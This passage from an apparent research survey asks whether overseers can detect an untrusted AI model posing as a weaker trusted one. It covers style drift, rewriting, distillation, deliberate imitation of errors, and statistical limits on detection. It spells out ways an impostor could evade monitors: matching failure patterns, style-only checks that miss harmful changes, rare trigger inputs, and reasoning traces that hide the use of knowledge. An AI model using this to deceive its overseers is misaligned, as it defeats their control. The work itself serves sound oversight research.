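Tian reports that the drift was still 6.2 logits six turns after a takeover, close to its initial size, but also that it decays within one or two turns and then stays above zero up to the twelfth turn. These are hard to reconcile, so I would rely on the finding that the effect lasts and not on any particular rate of decline. It seems to last because the earlier answers remain in the conversation. When Tian replaced them with the substitute's own restatement after the takeover, most of the lasting drift disappeared for the local models. The drift carried over only weakly to an unrelated new task.

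Some models drift much more than others. The local open models drifted by 6.8 to 12.9 logits. When Tian reversed the roles and had the leading closed models continue conversations that open models had begun, Sonnet drifted by 4.0 logits and Sol by 0.2. These smaller shifts are mildly reassuring because the untrusted model is usually the more capable one. But the result covers only two models, and an overseer's trusted model may well be a smaller relative of the untrusted one rather than an unrelated open model.

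The scripted users may also have exaggerated the effect. With messages from real conversations, the drift was about the same for one pair of local models and somewhat smaller for a second. For the other two pairs, it fell from 8.4 to 4.4 logits and from 8.1 to 2.4.

An organisation could cause this kind of drift by accident if its trusted model started a job and its untrusted model took over the harder parts. A reviewer would see one conversation in a fairly uniform style. Reference samples from fresh conversations would be poor evidence of which model wrote an answer, because the trusted model's own answers also change as a conversation gets longer. Tian therefore proposes comparing each answer with the answers that the model claimed to have written it gives to the same conversation history.

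### Rewriting by another model

Sun and colleagues' classifier worked well on paraphrased answers, but they had trained it on such answers. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, tested a classifier trained only on original passages. Seven models wrote passages about financial risk, and the classifier, which used single words and pairs of words, identified the right model 98.7% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Other models then rewrote the passages.

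Translating a passage into another language and back barely affected accuracy, which was 96.7%. Paraphrasing lowered it to 53.1%, and having the rewriting model match the style of the risk sections in US companies' annual reports lowered it to 29.0%. A neural classifier scored 9.4% on the style-matched passages, so the problem was not limited to classifiers that use word counts.

Accuracy recovered to between 99.3% and 99.8% when classifiers were trained on data that included similar rewrites. When Armstrong left one type of rewrite out of training, accuracy on that type averaged 95.7%, with a low of 83.4% for rewrites in the style of annual reports. These classifiers used character sequences instead of words, which may account for some of the gain.

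The rewritten passages must therefore have contained plenty of evidence about their original authors, and the first classifier had learned to rely on the wrong features. Some of that evidence was probably in the content, because the rewrites were meant to preserve what each passage covered. But all the passages were about one subject and all the rewrites came from one experimental set-up, so I would not expect 99% on an unfamiliar kind of rewrite.

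Armstrong also tested a classifier that could decline to name a single author when it was unsure. On paraphrased passages, it usually declined, and it gave a single wrong name in only 0.3% of cases. On passages rewritten in the style of annual reports, it gave a single wrong name in 41% of cases, and in 86% of cases for one of the seven models. A monitor that sends only uncertain cases to a person would have attributed most of that model's passages to another model without human review.

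AI text remained almost perfectly distinguishable from human text after every kind of rewrite, at least with the human passages Armstrong used for comparison. This doesn't help an overseer who needs to tell which of two AI models wrote something.

A rewrite that removes one model's signature does not necessarily add the intended one. Tian gave two open models sample passages and asked them to edit conversations into a particular model's style. On the classifier's scale, the original texts by the two target models differed by 15 to 24 logits, but the edited versions differed by at most 1.5. The edits drifted towards the editors' own styles, and the classifier attributed 38% of the edits by one editor, OLMo, to OLMo. The editors had only three passages to work from, though, and a more deliberate attempt might do better.

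### Training on another model's outputs

Distillation changes the model itself, so the new style does not depend on a prompt or an editor. Developers send a large number of prompts to one model, the teacher, and save its replies. They then adjust another model, the student, to make those replies more probable. For a prompt *x* and a teacher's reply *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, training tries to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

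L = −[ln P(*y*₁ | *x*) + ln P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + ln P(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)]

Here P is the student's probability for each token. If the teacher begins a reply with "Certainly" and the student gives that word a probability of 0.01, the word adds 4.6 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.3, the word adds only 1.2. The same formula applies to the tokens that solve the problem, so the student learns the teacher's phrasing along with its reasoning.

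Developers can filter out some of a teacher model's most obvious habits. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B used numbered "Step" headings in all 200 answers examined, about seven times per answer, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the phrase "Let's solve this step by step" in a third of its answers. The paper also cites earlier work in which a customised prompt template suppressed such habits during distillation. A student model that doesn't use its teacher's headings may therefore still have learned a great deal from that teacher.

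A company that wants to know whether a rival has trained on its model's outputs can plant a mark in them. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, point out that existing methods often have to make the text of the company's model (the teacher) considerably worse before the rival's model (the student) reliably picks up the mark. They propose choosing the tokens that should make the mark easiest to detect in the student. Without a planted mark, investigators have to rely on the resemblance between the two models' outputs.

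#### Open models that read like Claude

Some recent open models closely resemble other companies' models. In the experiment by Desai and colleagues, the three best guessers attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named Moonshot for 93% of the texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by K2.6, but for none of those by the next release, K3.

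Desai and colleagues connect this with public reports of distillation. US agencies stated in a joint advisory that Moonshot trained K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic reported that Zhipu ran a 17-day campaign to extract data from Claude Opus 4.8 in June and July 2026, and GLM-5.3 came out in August.

Many of the errors probably occurred because a guesser names a familiar lab when it does not recognise the author. When the guessers attributed an open model's text to Claude, they usually mentioned few of the traits they otherwise treated as typical of Claude. K3 and GLM-5.3 were exceptions. All three guessers noticed Claude's dry wit in these models' texts, and one also noticed its spaced dashes and asides in brackets. The case that the model took on Claude's style is stronger for K3 than for GLM-5.3, because Fable 5.2 had never been good at recognising GLM models and so could not show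 a sudden change.

Burrows' Delta is a better check because it is calculated from word and punctuation counts, so a model's fame cannot affect the result. Among models from outside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the guessers most often attributed texts to Claude when the model that wrote them was closer to Claude than to GPT on this measure (correlation 0.85). The newest Kimi, GLM and MiniMax models and Qwen3.8 Max were between 0.21 and 0.24 from their nearest Claude or GPT model, while earlier releases from the same labs were at least 0.27 away. When Desai and colleagues split one model's texts into two random halves, the halves were about 0.20 apart, so on these features K3 was almost as close to a Claude model as the two halves were to each other.

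Another possibility is that recent models are all converging on the same dense style. Desai and colleagues measured six features of this style, such as long strings of nouns, and removed their influence from the comparison. K3 and GLM-5.3 were still closest to a Claude model in stories, news and opinion pieces. But K3's shift towards Claude shrank to 48% of its original size, and GLM-5.3's to 71%. General convergence may therefore explain up to about half of K3's shift.

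Anthropic reported more extraction by Alibaba than by any other lab and linked it to Alibaba's Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.7 models. Yet Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 89% of the texts by Qwen3.6 27B to Alibaba. If Anthropic's account is right, a lab can distil from another company's model on a large scale and keep its own recognisable style. The effect on style may depend on what the student learns from the teacher. Training on code written by the teacher, for example, might have little effect on the student's prose.

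#### Students that remain distinct from their teachers

A student can resemble its teacher more than it resembles other labs' models and still be easy to tell apart from it. Modarres and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish teacher from student in three pairs of models, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was 74.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and its 4-billion-parameter student, 77.9% for the 27-billion- and 2-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, and 99.6% for Mistral NeMo 12B and its 8-billion-parameter student.

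The Llama teacher and student were easier to distinguish than any of the six pairs of ordinary Llama models in the same study. Training on a teacher's outputs evidently does not guarantee a closer resemblance than belonging to the same family. The Mistral result needs careful interpretation, because length and layout alone distinguished teacher from student with 99.3% accuracy. The student's answers must have looked visibly different, and anyone who wanted to hide the difference could start by changing their length and layout. For Llama and Gemma, no single kind of evidence gave more than 73% accuracy, so the differences were weaker but spread across more kinds of evidence.

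Desai and colleagues asked guessers which lab a text sounded like, without giving them any samples. In the test by Modarres and colleagues, the guesser first trained on hundreds of examples from each of two known models, then had to identify which of them wrote a text. An overseer with access to both models can run this second kind of test and should give it more weight than the first. A maintainer who receives code or text from strangers may have only its general resemblance to a lab's style to go on, and K3 is an example of how misleading that can be.

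### What moves easily and what persists

Layout and stock phrases transfer most easily from one model to another. A model picks up formatting from the conversation, and developers can remove headings that a teacher model often uses before training a student model on its outputs. Human reviewers are also most likely to notice these features, so a text's apparent resemblance to the trusted model's writing is weak evidence of which model wrote it.

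Small habits in very common words are harder to change by request. Gupta and Ishihara found that many of the features that best distinguished the six imitators and the human reviewers were words such as "I've", "it's", "don't" and "The". Several contractions appeared twice on the list of top features, probably once with a straight apostrophe and once with a curly one. Nobody had told the models to pay attention to apostrophes, and few readers would have noticed them. A model that knew about the classifier could correct that habit, but it would have to find and correct many others as well.

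Training changes a model's style more deeply than prompting does. The measure that placed K3 so close to Claude is based mainly on how models use the 150 most common words, and this sort of habit persisted even after an explicit request to imitate someone else. So overseers cannot assume that common-word habits are permanent, particularly if one of their models learned from the other.

A model's choice of what to include seems to survive rewriting best, because an editor who keeps the content also keeps that choice. This would explain why Armstrong's classifiers recovered so well after retraining. The choice of content offers less protection when the task determines what to include, as with a short correction to someone else's code.

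Much of the apparent loss of a signature came from a mismatch between the text and the classifier's training data. Overseers who run both models can reduce that mismatch by training the classifier on samples collected in the conditions they expect, including jobs that the untrusted model took over halfway and texts that another model edited. The likely gain varies widely, since retraining brought Armstrong's classifiers back to about 99% but raised detection of Haiku standing in for Sonnet only from 54% to 62%.

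## Whether a stronger model can pass for a weaker one

A stronger untrusted model that copied a weaker trusted model's phrasing perfectly would still stand out if it kept solving problems that the trusted model cannot solve. To avoid this, it would have to get the same questions wrong, make the same mistakes, and make them equally often when someone repeats a question.

The mistakes also have to be consistent with each other. A model that cannot add fractions with different denominators will fail at recipes and probability problems that need this step, but may multiply fractions well. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) similarly requires each mistake by a model playing a student to follow from one stated limit on what the student knows. Outside that limit, the model should neither use an expert's shortcuts nor fail at random.

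A single output is weak evidence of a model's ability unless the task is hard. Suppose the trusted model solves a certain problem 5% of the time and the untrusted model solves it 90% of the time. A correct solution then multiplies the odds that the untrusted model wrote it by 18. A wrong answer is much weaker evidence for the trusted model than the same arithmetic suggests, because the untrusted model can give a wrong answer on purpose. The comparison only helps with work that is supposed to come from the trusted model, since an operator who gives hard jobs to the untrusted model already expects it to do better.

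### The same score with different failures

Suppose a weak model solves 60 of 100 questions. A stronger model that could solve all 100 matches this score by giving wrong answers to 40 questions chosen at random. Each question that the weak model fails has a 40% chance of being among those 40, so the two models share 40 × 0.4 = 16 failures on average. The number of shared failures will be between 11 and 21 about 98% of the time. On average, the stronger model will correctly answer 24 of the questions that the weak model failed, and anyone who compares their answers question by question will see this.

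Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used this idea to compare people with image-recognition networks. Their measure, error consistency, starts from the share of questions on which both test-takers are right or both are wrong, *c*_obs. It then allows for the share that two unrelated test-takers with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ would reach by luck:

*c*_exp = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

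κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

A κ of 0 means that the two agree no more often than they would by chance, and a κ of 1 means that they always succeed and fail together. In the example, *c*_exp is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52.

A more careful imitator would fail mostly on hard questions. Suppose that 50 questions are easy and 50 are hard, and that the weak model fails 5 of the easy ones and 35 of the hard ones. An imitator that had these numbers, but no information about which questions the weak model fails, could pick 5 easy and 35 hard questions at random to fail.

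| How the imitator chooses its 40 failures | Shared failures, on average | Questions with the same outcome | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 16 | 52 | 0 |
| At random, 5 easy and 35 hard | 25 | 70 | 0.38 |
| By copying the weak model's failures | 40 | 100 | 1 |

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that if two test-takers have the same accuracy, and one copies some responses from the other and gives the rest independently, κ equals the share copied. So knowing which half of the questions is hard helps the imitator about as much as copying 38% of the weak model's results.

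The trusted model may fail different questions each time it takes the test, so an overseer shouldn't expect a κ of 1 even between two of its own runs. The agreement between those runs is the fair baseline for judging an imitator. If they share only 30 failures, an imitator that shares 30 with the trusted model has done as well as a second run of the model itself.

Unrelated models also make the same mistakes more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models overlapped more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question agreed on the wrong option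 87% of the time on average. Giving the same tempting wrong answer as the trusted model is therefore weak evidence of being that model, and overseers need to know how often other models agree with it.

The measure also needs many questions. Klein and colleagues found that even with 400 questions, the 95% confidence interval for κ is about 0.2 wide. They also warn against comparing test-takers with very different scores. If one of them gets everything right, κ is 0 whatever the other does.

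### Models that play children and students

Most of the evidence on whether models can hold back their abilities comes from experiments in which researchers asked them to play people who know less, such as children. This evidence is indirect because imitating a child is different from imitating a weaker model, but it does help distinguish models that only sound less able from those that also perform worse.

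In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) had models play participants in a study of general knowledge, with ten questions such as the melting point of aluminium. Real people's estimates vary widely, but most participants simulated by the most recent models of the time gave exactly the right answer to obscure questions, an effect they named the "hyper-accuracy distortion". Earlier models did not show it, and Aher and colleagues suspected that training models to be more truthful was the cause. When they asked GPT-4 for a story about a five-year-old wondering how far away the moon is, the girl in the story worked out that a car would take 3,982 hours, or 166 days, to get there.

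Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2024) were more optimistic in *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*. They ran 1,296 conversations in which GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 played a child aged one to six. In one task, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and his mother moves it to a drawer. The child must say where Maxi will look. Three-year-olds often fail because they don't yet allow for Maxi's mistaken belief. Both models generally used simpler language and gave fewer correct answers when playing younger children. But in the Maxi task, GPT-4 was usually right even as a one-year-old. One simulated child gave the correct answer in convincing baby talk: "Cup-cup! Choco!"

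Newer models still have this problem. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, used a much better standard of comparison, 71,789 answers to reading questions by 2,359 Norwegian schoolchildren. They told six models to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old who may not always be right. The children in the comparison group averaged 68.7%, while the models averaged between 95.6% and 98.5%. Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of the most capable models, was the worst at imitating a child.

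Balog and Bakken then tried several ways to bring two of the models down to the children's level. The right-hand column below gives the rank correlation between question difficulty for the simulated children and for the real ones. A correlation of 1 would mean the order of difficulty was the same for both.

| Method | Distance from children's average, in points (Llama 3.3 70B / Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) | Match on which questions are hard |
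|---|---|---|
| Told to act as a fifth-grader | 27.9 / 28.5 | 0.18 / 0.22 |
| Told to get about two in three right | 27.7 / 7.3 | 0.21 / 0.32 |
| Correct answers flipped at random | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.07 / 0.09 |
| Allowed to remember only four facts from the text | 3.7 / 3.1 | 0.30 / 0.30 |
| A second group of real children | 2.6 | 0.85 |

Flipping answers at random gives the same result on real data as in the 100-question example. It matches the average almost exactly but reveals next to nothing about which questions are hard. Asking Llama to get a third of the questions wrong had almost no effect. Limiting memory worked better. The model first noted up to four facts, then answered from those notes without seeing the text. Its score came close to the children's, but it still mostly failed on different questions. Pure guessing scored 0.32 on how well its failures matched the children's, about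 as well as any method in the table, probably because questions with several boxes to tick are hard for both children and guessers.

More elaborate role-play prompts have not solved the problem either. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, gave 11 models 489 questions from the US national school assessment. One prompt told the model to consider whether an average student would get the question right and, if not, to choose the most plausible wrong answer. No combination of model and prompt matched the average student in both subjects at all three grade levels, though some weaker models came close by coincidence.

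The best results come from mathematics. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), the difficulty of questions for simulated students correlated with their difficulty for real students at 0.75 to 0.82. Most models that were worse at mathematics simulated students better. But simulated and real students had the same most common wrong answer on only about 31% to 47% of questions, modestly above chance. A model can apparently learn which questions a group finds hard without learning which mistakes the group makes.

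### Pretending not to know what happened

A trusted model can also be weaker because it is older and its training data leaves out recent events. A newer model imitating it would have to answer as though those events had not happened.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* with nine models and nearly 500 yes-or-no forecasting questions. Some questions were settled before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, and the rest after the latest. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. Models that could do this should forecast both groups equally well.

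The score was the Brier score, (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The instruction closed 48% of the gap between the two groups of questions. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics, perhaps because major political events are widely reported.

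The newer questions might have been harder. To check, Li and colleagues took questions from late 2024, which fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's stated cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek did better on these, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204 (lower is better), although GPT-5.1 was slightly better on questions that were new to both. This comparison covers only one pair of models, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) cautions that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past its stated cutoff. If GPT-5.1's did, however, that would tend to hide the effect by giving GPT-5.1 some hindsight too.

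The models' written reasoning rarely mentioned later events. Among models trained specifically to reason, 98.8% of the reasoning was free of such references, slightly more than for the other models, yet their gap was larger (0.097 compared with 0.067). A monitor that read only the reasoning would have concluded that the models were following the instruction, even though their scores showed that they were still using what they knew.

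### Learning the errors from examples

Most of these imitators worked from an instruction or a description, although Milička and colleagues gave some of theirs about 100 lines of real conversation between a child and a parent. There is good evidence that examples help, and an untrusted model might have thousands of the trusted model's answers to learn from, including wrong ones.

Chess is the clearest case. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) repeats a common complaint that strong programs on a weak setting give away a piece early and then play like a grandmaster. The program Maia, introduced in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), learned from games by people at a particular level. A version trained on strong amateurs still correctly predicted 46% of the moves of much weaker players, matching the best result for the conventional engines Stockfish and Leela at any level. Its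 successor, *Maia-2* (2024), improved most clearly at predicting errors and blunders. However, these programs imitate whole groups of players and still miss a large share of individual moves.

Distillation can pass on mistakes as well as style. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) compared networks that classify sprays of particles from collisions. In all 30 pairs of teacher and student, the student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the same network did when trained without a teacher. Students rarely copy their teachers exactly, and in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), their agreement with their teachers was always below 100%.

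A student can also learn where its teacher goes wrong without learning the same mistake. *ErrOPD* (2026) describes a teacher trained to replace the seventh product code in a list with a specific false code, which it did in 18.5% of samples. Under one training method, the student learned to stop giving the real code at that position but did not learn the teacher's false one. Checking only whether each model's answers are right or wrong would miss this difference, so overseers should also compare the wrong answers.

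The closest evidence on whether a strong model can imitate a weaker one comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), in which researchers trained strong models on the answers of weaker ones. The strong models copied some of the weaker models' errors, but larger models copied fewer than smaller ones did, even though the training rewarded agreement with the weak model. A wide gap in ability seems to make the errors harder to learn, at least with limited data.

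The same work warns against relying on this, because its strong models had not learned to imitate weak models during their original training, and future models may do so more easily. This concern is stronger now that newer models train on so much text by older ones. An imitator could also learn separately when to fail. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trains a model to predict whether another model, identified by name, will answer a question correctly.

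None of these experiments gave a strong language model many of one weaker model's answers and then checked, on new questions, whether the strong model's failures matched the weaker model's as closely as a second run of the weaker model would. Until someone does this, overseers have reason to keep a private set of questions with the trusted model's repeated answers to them. An imitator would then have to predict failures it had never seen, including related ones that should occur together. The set would need several hundred questions to give a clear result, and it would test the model only on those questions, not on ordinary work, which seldom comes with known correct answers.

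## What statistics says about telling two models apart

The more alike two models are, the more outputs a test needs to tell them apart. The total variation distance, a measure of how different two models' outputs are, limits how well any test can do on a single output. It also limits how much more harm an imitator can do than the model it imitates.

### The best possible test on one output

For a given request, let P(*y*) be the probability that the trusted model writes the reply *y*, and Q(*y*) the probability that the untrusted model does. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any one set of replies *A*:

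TV(P, Q) = max |P(*A*) − Q(*A*)| = ½ Σ |P(*y*) − Q(*y*)|

The maximum is over all sets *A*, and the sum is over all possible replies. The distance is 0 if the models are identical and 1 if no reply could come from both. The two formulas agree because the gap is widest on the set of replies that one model is more likely to write than the other. Each model's probabilities add up to 1, so the first model's excess on that set equals its shortfall on the remaining replies, and each is half of the sum.

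A test that reads one reply and either passes it or flags it is really just a choice of *A*, the set of replies to flag. The share of the untrusted model's replies that it flags, its true positive rate, is Q(*A*). Its false positive rate is P(*A*). It follows at once that

true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ TV(P, Q)

In the earlier JavaScript example, the rule caught 80% of the untrusted model's programs and wrongly flagged 30% of the trusted model's, so the distance is at least 0.5. If the opening comment were the only difference between the models, the distance would be exactly 0.5 and no test could beat that rule. With equal numbers of programs from each model, the smallest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), or 25% here. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) derives this formula for AI and human essays. A better classifier cannot remove the remaining errors, because they come from texts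 that either author might have written.

The limit is severe when overseers can tolerate few false alarms. At a distance of 0.1 and a false positive rate of 1%, the best possible test catches 11% of the untrusted model's replies.

Garland (2026) points out in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* that if a classifier has accuracy *a* on equal numbers of outputs from two sources, the distance between the sources is at least 2*a* − 1. The 79.4% accuracy that Modarres and colleagues reached on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini implies a distance of at least 0.59 on their prompts. But a classifier's failure does not show that two models are close, because a better classifier might succeed, as Armstrong's did after retraining.

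An operator who can read both models' token probabilities can also get an upper limit on the distance. The operator collects replies from the trusted model and averages ln(P(*y*)/Q(*y*)) over them. This estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*, which is how much higher the untrusted model's loss is on those replies than the trusted model's own. Pinsker's inequality then gives TV ≤ √(*D*/2). But *D* adds up over the tokens of a reply. To guarantee a distance below 0.1 on 500-token replies, the average difference has to be below 0.00004 per token. At 0.004 per token, the upper limit is already 1, which is true of any two models. The method can therefore certify little besides a nearly exact copy.

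### How evidence adds up

Overseers usually have more than one output to examine. If the outputs are independent, the odds from each one multiply, so many weak clues can amount to strong evidence. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) shows that if two sources differ at all, the distance between batches of *n* outputs approaches 1 exponentially fast as *n* grows. The paper puts the number of outputs needed to tell the sources apart on the order of 1/δ², where δ is the distance on one output.

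Suppose the trusted model ends 50% of its answers with a summary and the imitator ends 55% of its answers that way. One model wrote the whole batch. The overseers want a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a batch from the trusted model and an 80% chance of flagging one from the imitator, which statisticians call 80% power. For trait rates *p* and *q*, the usual approximation is

*n* = [(1.645 √(*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.842 √(*q*(1 − *q*))) / (*q* − *p*)]²

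This gives about 620 outputs, of which the trusted model would write 310 summaries on average, with a standard deviation of 12.4. The overseers flag the batch if it contains 331 or more. The trusted model would reach that threshold, which is 1.645 standard deviations above its average, by chance about 5% of the time. The imitator would average 341 summaries and reach the threshold about 80% of the time.

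A trait that the trusted model never shows is far more useful, because seeing it once is enough to identify the imitator. If the trait appears in 5% of the imitator's outputs, the chance of seeing none in *n* outputs is 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 20% at 32 outputs.

If the imitator writes only a fraction *f* of the outputs and the trusted model writes the rest, the gap in the trait's overall frequency shrinks from *q* − *p* to *f*(*q* − *p*). The last column of this table shows the effect when *f* is 0.1.

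| Trait in the trusted model's outputs | Trait in the imitator's outputs | Outputs needed if the imitator writes all | Outputs needed if it writes a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | about 620 | about 62,000 |
| 50% | 50.5% | about 62,000 | about 6.2 million |
| 0% | 5% | 32 | 322 |

Detecting a gap a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many outputs if the trait is common, but only ten times as many if the trusted model never shows it. If the trait is the only difference between the models, the first and last rows have the same total variation distance, 0.05, yet one test needs about 20 times as many outputs as the other. So it is safer to read 1/δ² as the number of outputs that is always enough, although Chakraborty and colleagues present it as the number that a test requires.

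These figures are the best case because they assume that the overseers know the trusted model's exact rate and know in advance which trait to count. If the overseers have to estimate the rate from a reference sample, the first row requires about 1,230 outputs from each model. If they search through 1,000 traits at a 5% false positive rate, they would find about 50 apparent differences between two identical models. Keeping the chance of any false positive across the whole search at 5% raises the first row's 620 outputs to about 2,240.

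Outputs from the same conversation tend to resemble each other, so each one adds less evidence. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that, for dependent texts, the required number grows with the size of each group and the strength of the dependence. The usual correction in survey statistics is to multiply the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ for groups of *m* outputs with correlation ρ. With ten outputs per conversation and a correlation of 0.1, the required sample rises from 620 to nearly 1,200.

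Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on real text, measuring classifiers by AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random AI text higher than a random human one. Giving a simple classifier two texts from the same source instead of one raised its AUROC from 73% to 97%. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a second independent text would have raised the AUROC to only about 81%, so something else about the paired data probably helped.

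Telling two models apart is harder when nobody knows which trait to look for. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, so two samples will hardly ever contain the same long text. Canonne, Pote and Sarkar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models*, explain that comparing samples alone is infeasible at this scale without further assumptions. Their program, Anubis, also uses the probability that the suspected model gives to each text. It sorts texts into buckets by that probability and compares the number in each bucket with the number expected if the model had written them.

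Anubis was tested on answers to 164 Python problems by three small code models, with 2,000 answers per problem. It could usually distinguish batches in which the suspected model wrote at least 90% of the answers from batches in which it wrote at most 30%, with an AUROC above 0.9. It did worse when the two proportions were closer together. An untrusted model that wrote one answer in ten would be much harder to detect than the models in these tests.

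### Why a perfect copy is safe

Let *H* be the set of harmful replies to a request. *H* is one of the sets *A* in the definition of total variation distance, so the two models' probabilities of writing something in *H* cannot differ by more than that distance:

Q(*H*) ≤ P(*H*) + TV(P, Q)

The chance that the imitator writes something harmful is at most the trusted model's chance plus the distance between the two models. A perfect copy has a distance of zero, so it is as safe as the original, whatever its developers or overseers think of it. If the imitator is more likely than the trusted model to write something harmful, the distance between them must be at least the difference in those chances.

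When harm is rare, the bound is weak even if the distance is small. If the trusted model writes something harmful once in 100,000 replies, an imitator at a distance of 0.01 could do so about once in 100 replies, a thousand times as often.

Long jobs make this worse, because small differences build up. If two models differ by 0.001 at each step, the distance over 1,000 steps can reach 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.63. One mistake can also lead the imitator into situations the original would never have reached. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an older result for imitators that learn only from situations the original reaches. If such an imitator makes errors in those situations at a rate of ε per action, the guarantee for a job of *T* steps is only *T*²ε. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, that guarantee is useless after 100 steps.

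Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator that avoids this by asking for help. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator lets the demonstrator choose with the remaining probability. They prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, its probability with the imitator in charge also has an upper limit. In a small simulation of a travel agency, the imitator asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps. The proof assumes that the set of models includes the true demonstrator. It also covers only an imitator built to defer when unsure, so it doesn't apply to an untrusted model that happens to write like a trusted one.

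### Two gaps between looking alike and being safe

The harm bound uses the distance between complete replies. A monitor usually measures only a few features of a reply, such as word frequencies, layout or an anomaly score. Reducing replies to these features can shrink the distance but not increase it, so the measured distance may be much smaller than the true one.

Suppose an imitator matches the trusted model's word frequencies, comments and program length exactly, but leaves out a security check from every program. The measured distance is 0, but the true distance is close to 1 if the trusted model nearly always includes the check. Anubis, the method of Canonne and colleagues, has the same problem, because two models can put equal numbers of texts in every bucket and still write different texts within each bucket. Anubis therefore runs a second test inside the buckets. A monitor that measures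 only style misses such differences, and the harm bound then gives no protection.

The other gap comes from averaging over inputs. Suppose the imitator behaves exactly like the trusted model on 999 inputs in 1,000, and on the remaining one its replies have nothing in common with the trusted model's. The average distance is only 0.001, even though the imitator may do harm every time it receives one of the rare inputs. A service that handles a million ordinary requests a day would receive about 1,000 of them, and someone who knew which inputs they were could send them at will.

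Random testing can easily miss such an input. A random sample of 620 requests has a 54% chance of containing none, and it takes nearly 3,000 requests to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Choosing the questions works better where it is possible. Schnell notes that each questioning strategy produces its own pair of distributions, so a questioner who adapts to earlier answers can look for the strategy that makes the two distributions differ most. Auditors of commercial AI services do this when they choose their prompts. This approach still requires some idea of where the model might behave differently.

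### Checking the content instead

A monitor can also look for harm directly and ignore which model wrote the text. Suppose 10 of 10,000 outputs are harmful, and a content check catches half of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs | 10 | 5 |
| Harmless outputs | 9,990 | about 100 |
| Total | 10,000 | about 105 |

People therefore have about 105 outputs to review, about 5 of them harmful. The chance that the check misses all ten harmful outputs is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000, so even this mediocre check is very good for overseers who want to know whether a model is doing harm.

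A style test would do far worse here. If the imitator wrote only the ten harmful outputs, a test based on the trait with rates of 50% and 55% would need more than 600 million outputs. Even a test based on the trait that the trusted model never shows would need about 32,000.

The 99% figure assumes that the check misses each harmful output independently. If all ten contain the same kind of harm in the same disguise, the check may catch all of them or none, and the chance of finding any could be as low as 50%. Five harmful outputs also get through on average, which is unacceptable if a single one can do irreversible damage. These figures all assume that the check recognises half of the harmful outputs, which may be optimistic for subtle flaws in code.

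### Testers with limited resources

The total variation distance describes how well the best possible test could tell two models apart, but real monitors have limited memory, time and text. Two models might differ in ways that no practical monitor could find. Cryptographers use the same idea of a tester with limited resources to define when a message is undetectable.

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves a result of this kind about ordinary language-model training. The tester is a program that reads the start of a document and the next *k* tokens, then outputs 0 or 1. Its advantage is the difference between how often it outputs 1 when the model wrote those *k* tokens and how often it does so when they came from the real document, averaged over positions in documents from the training data.

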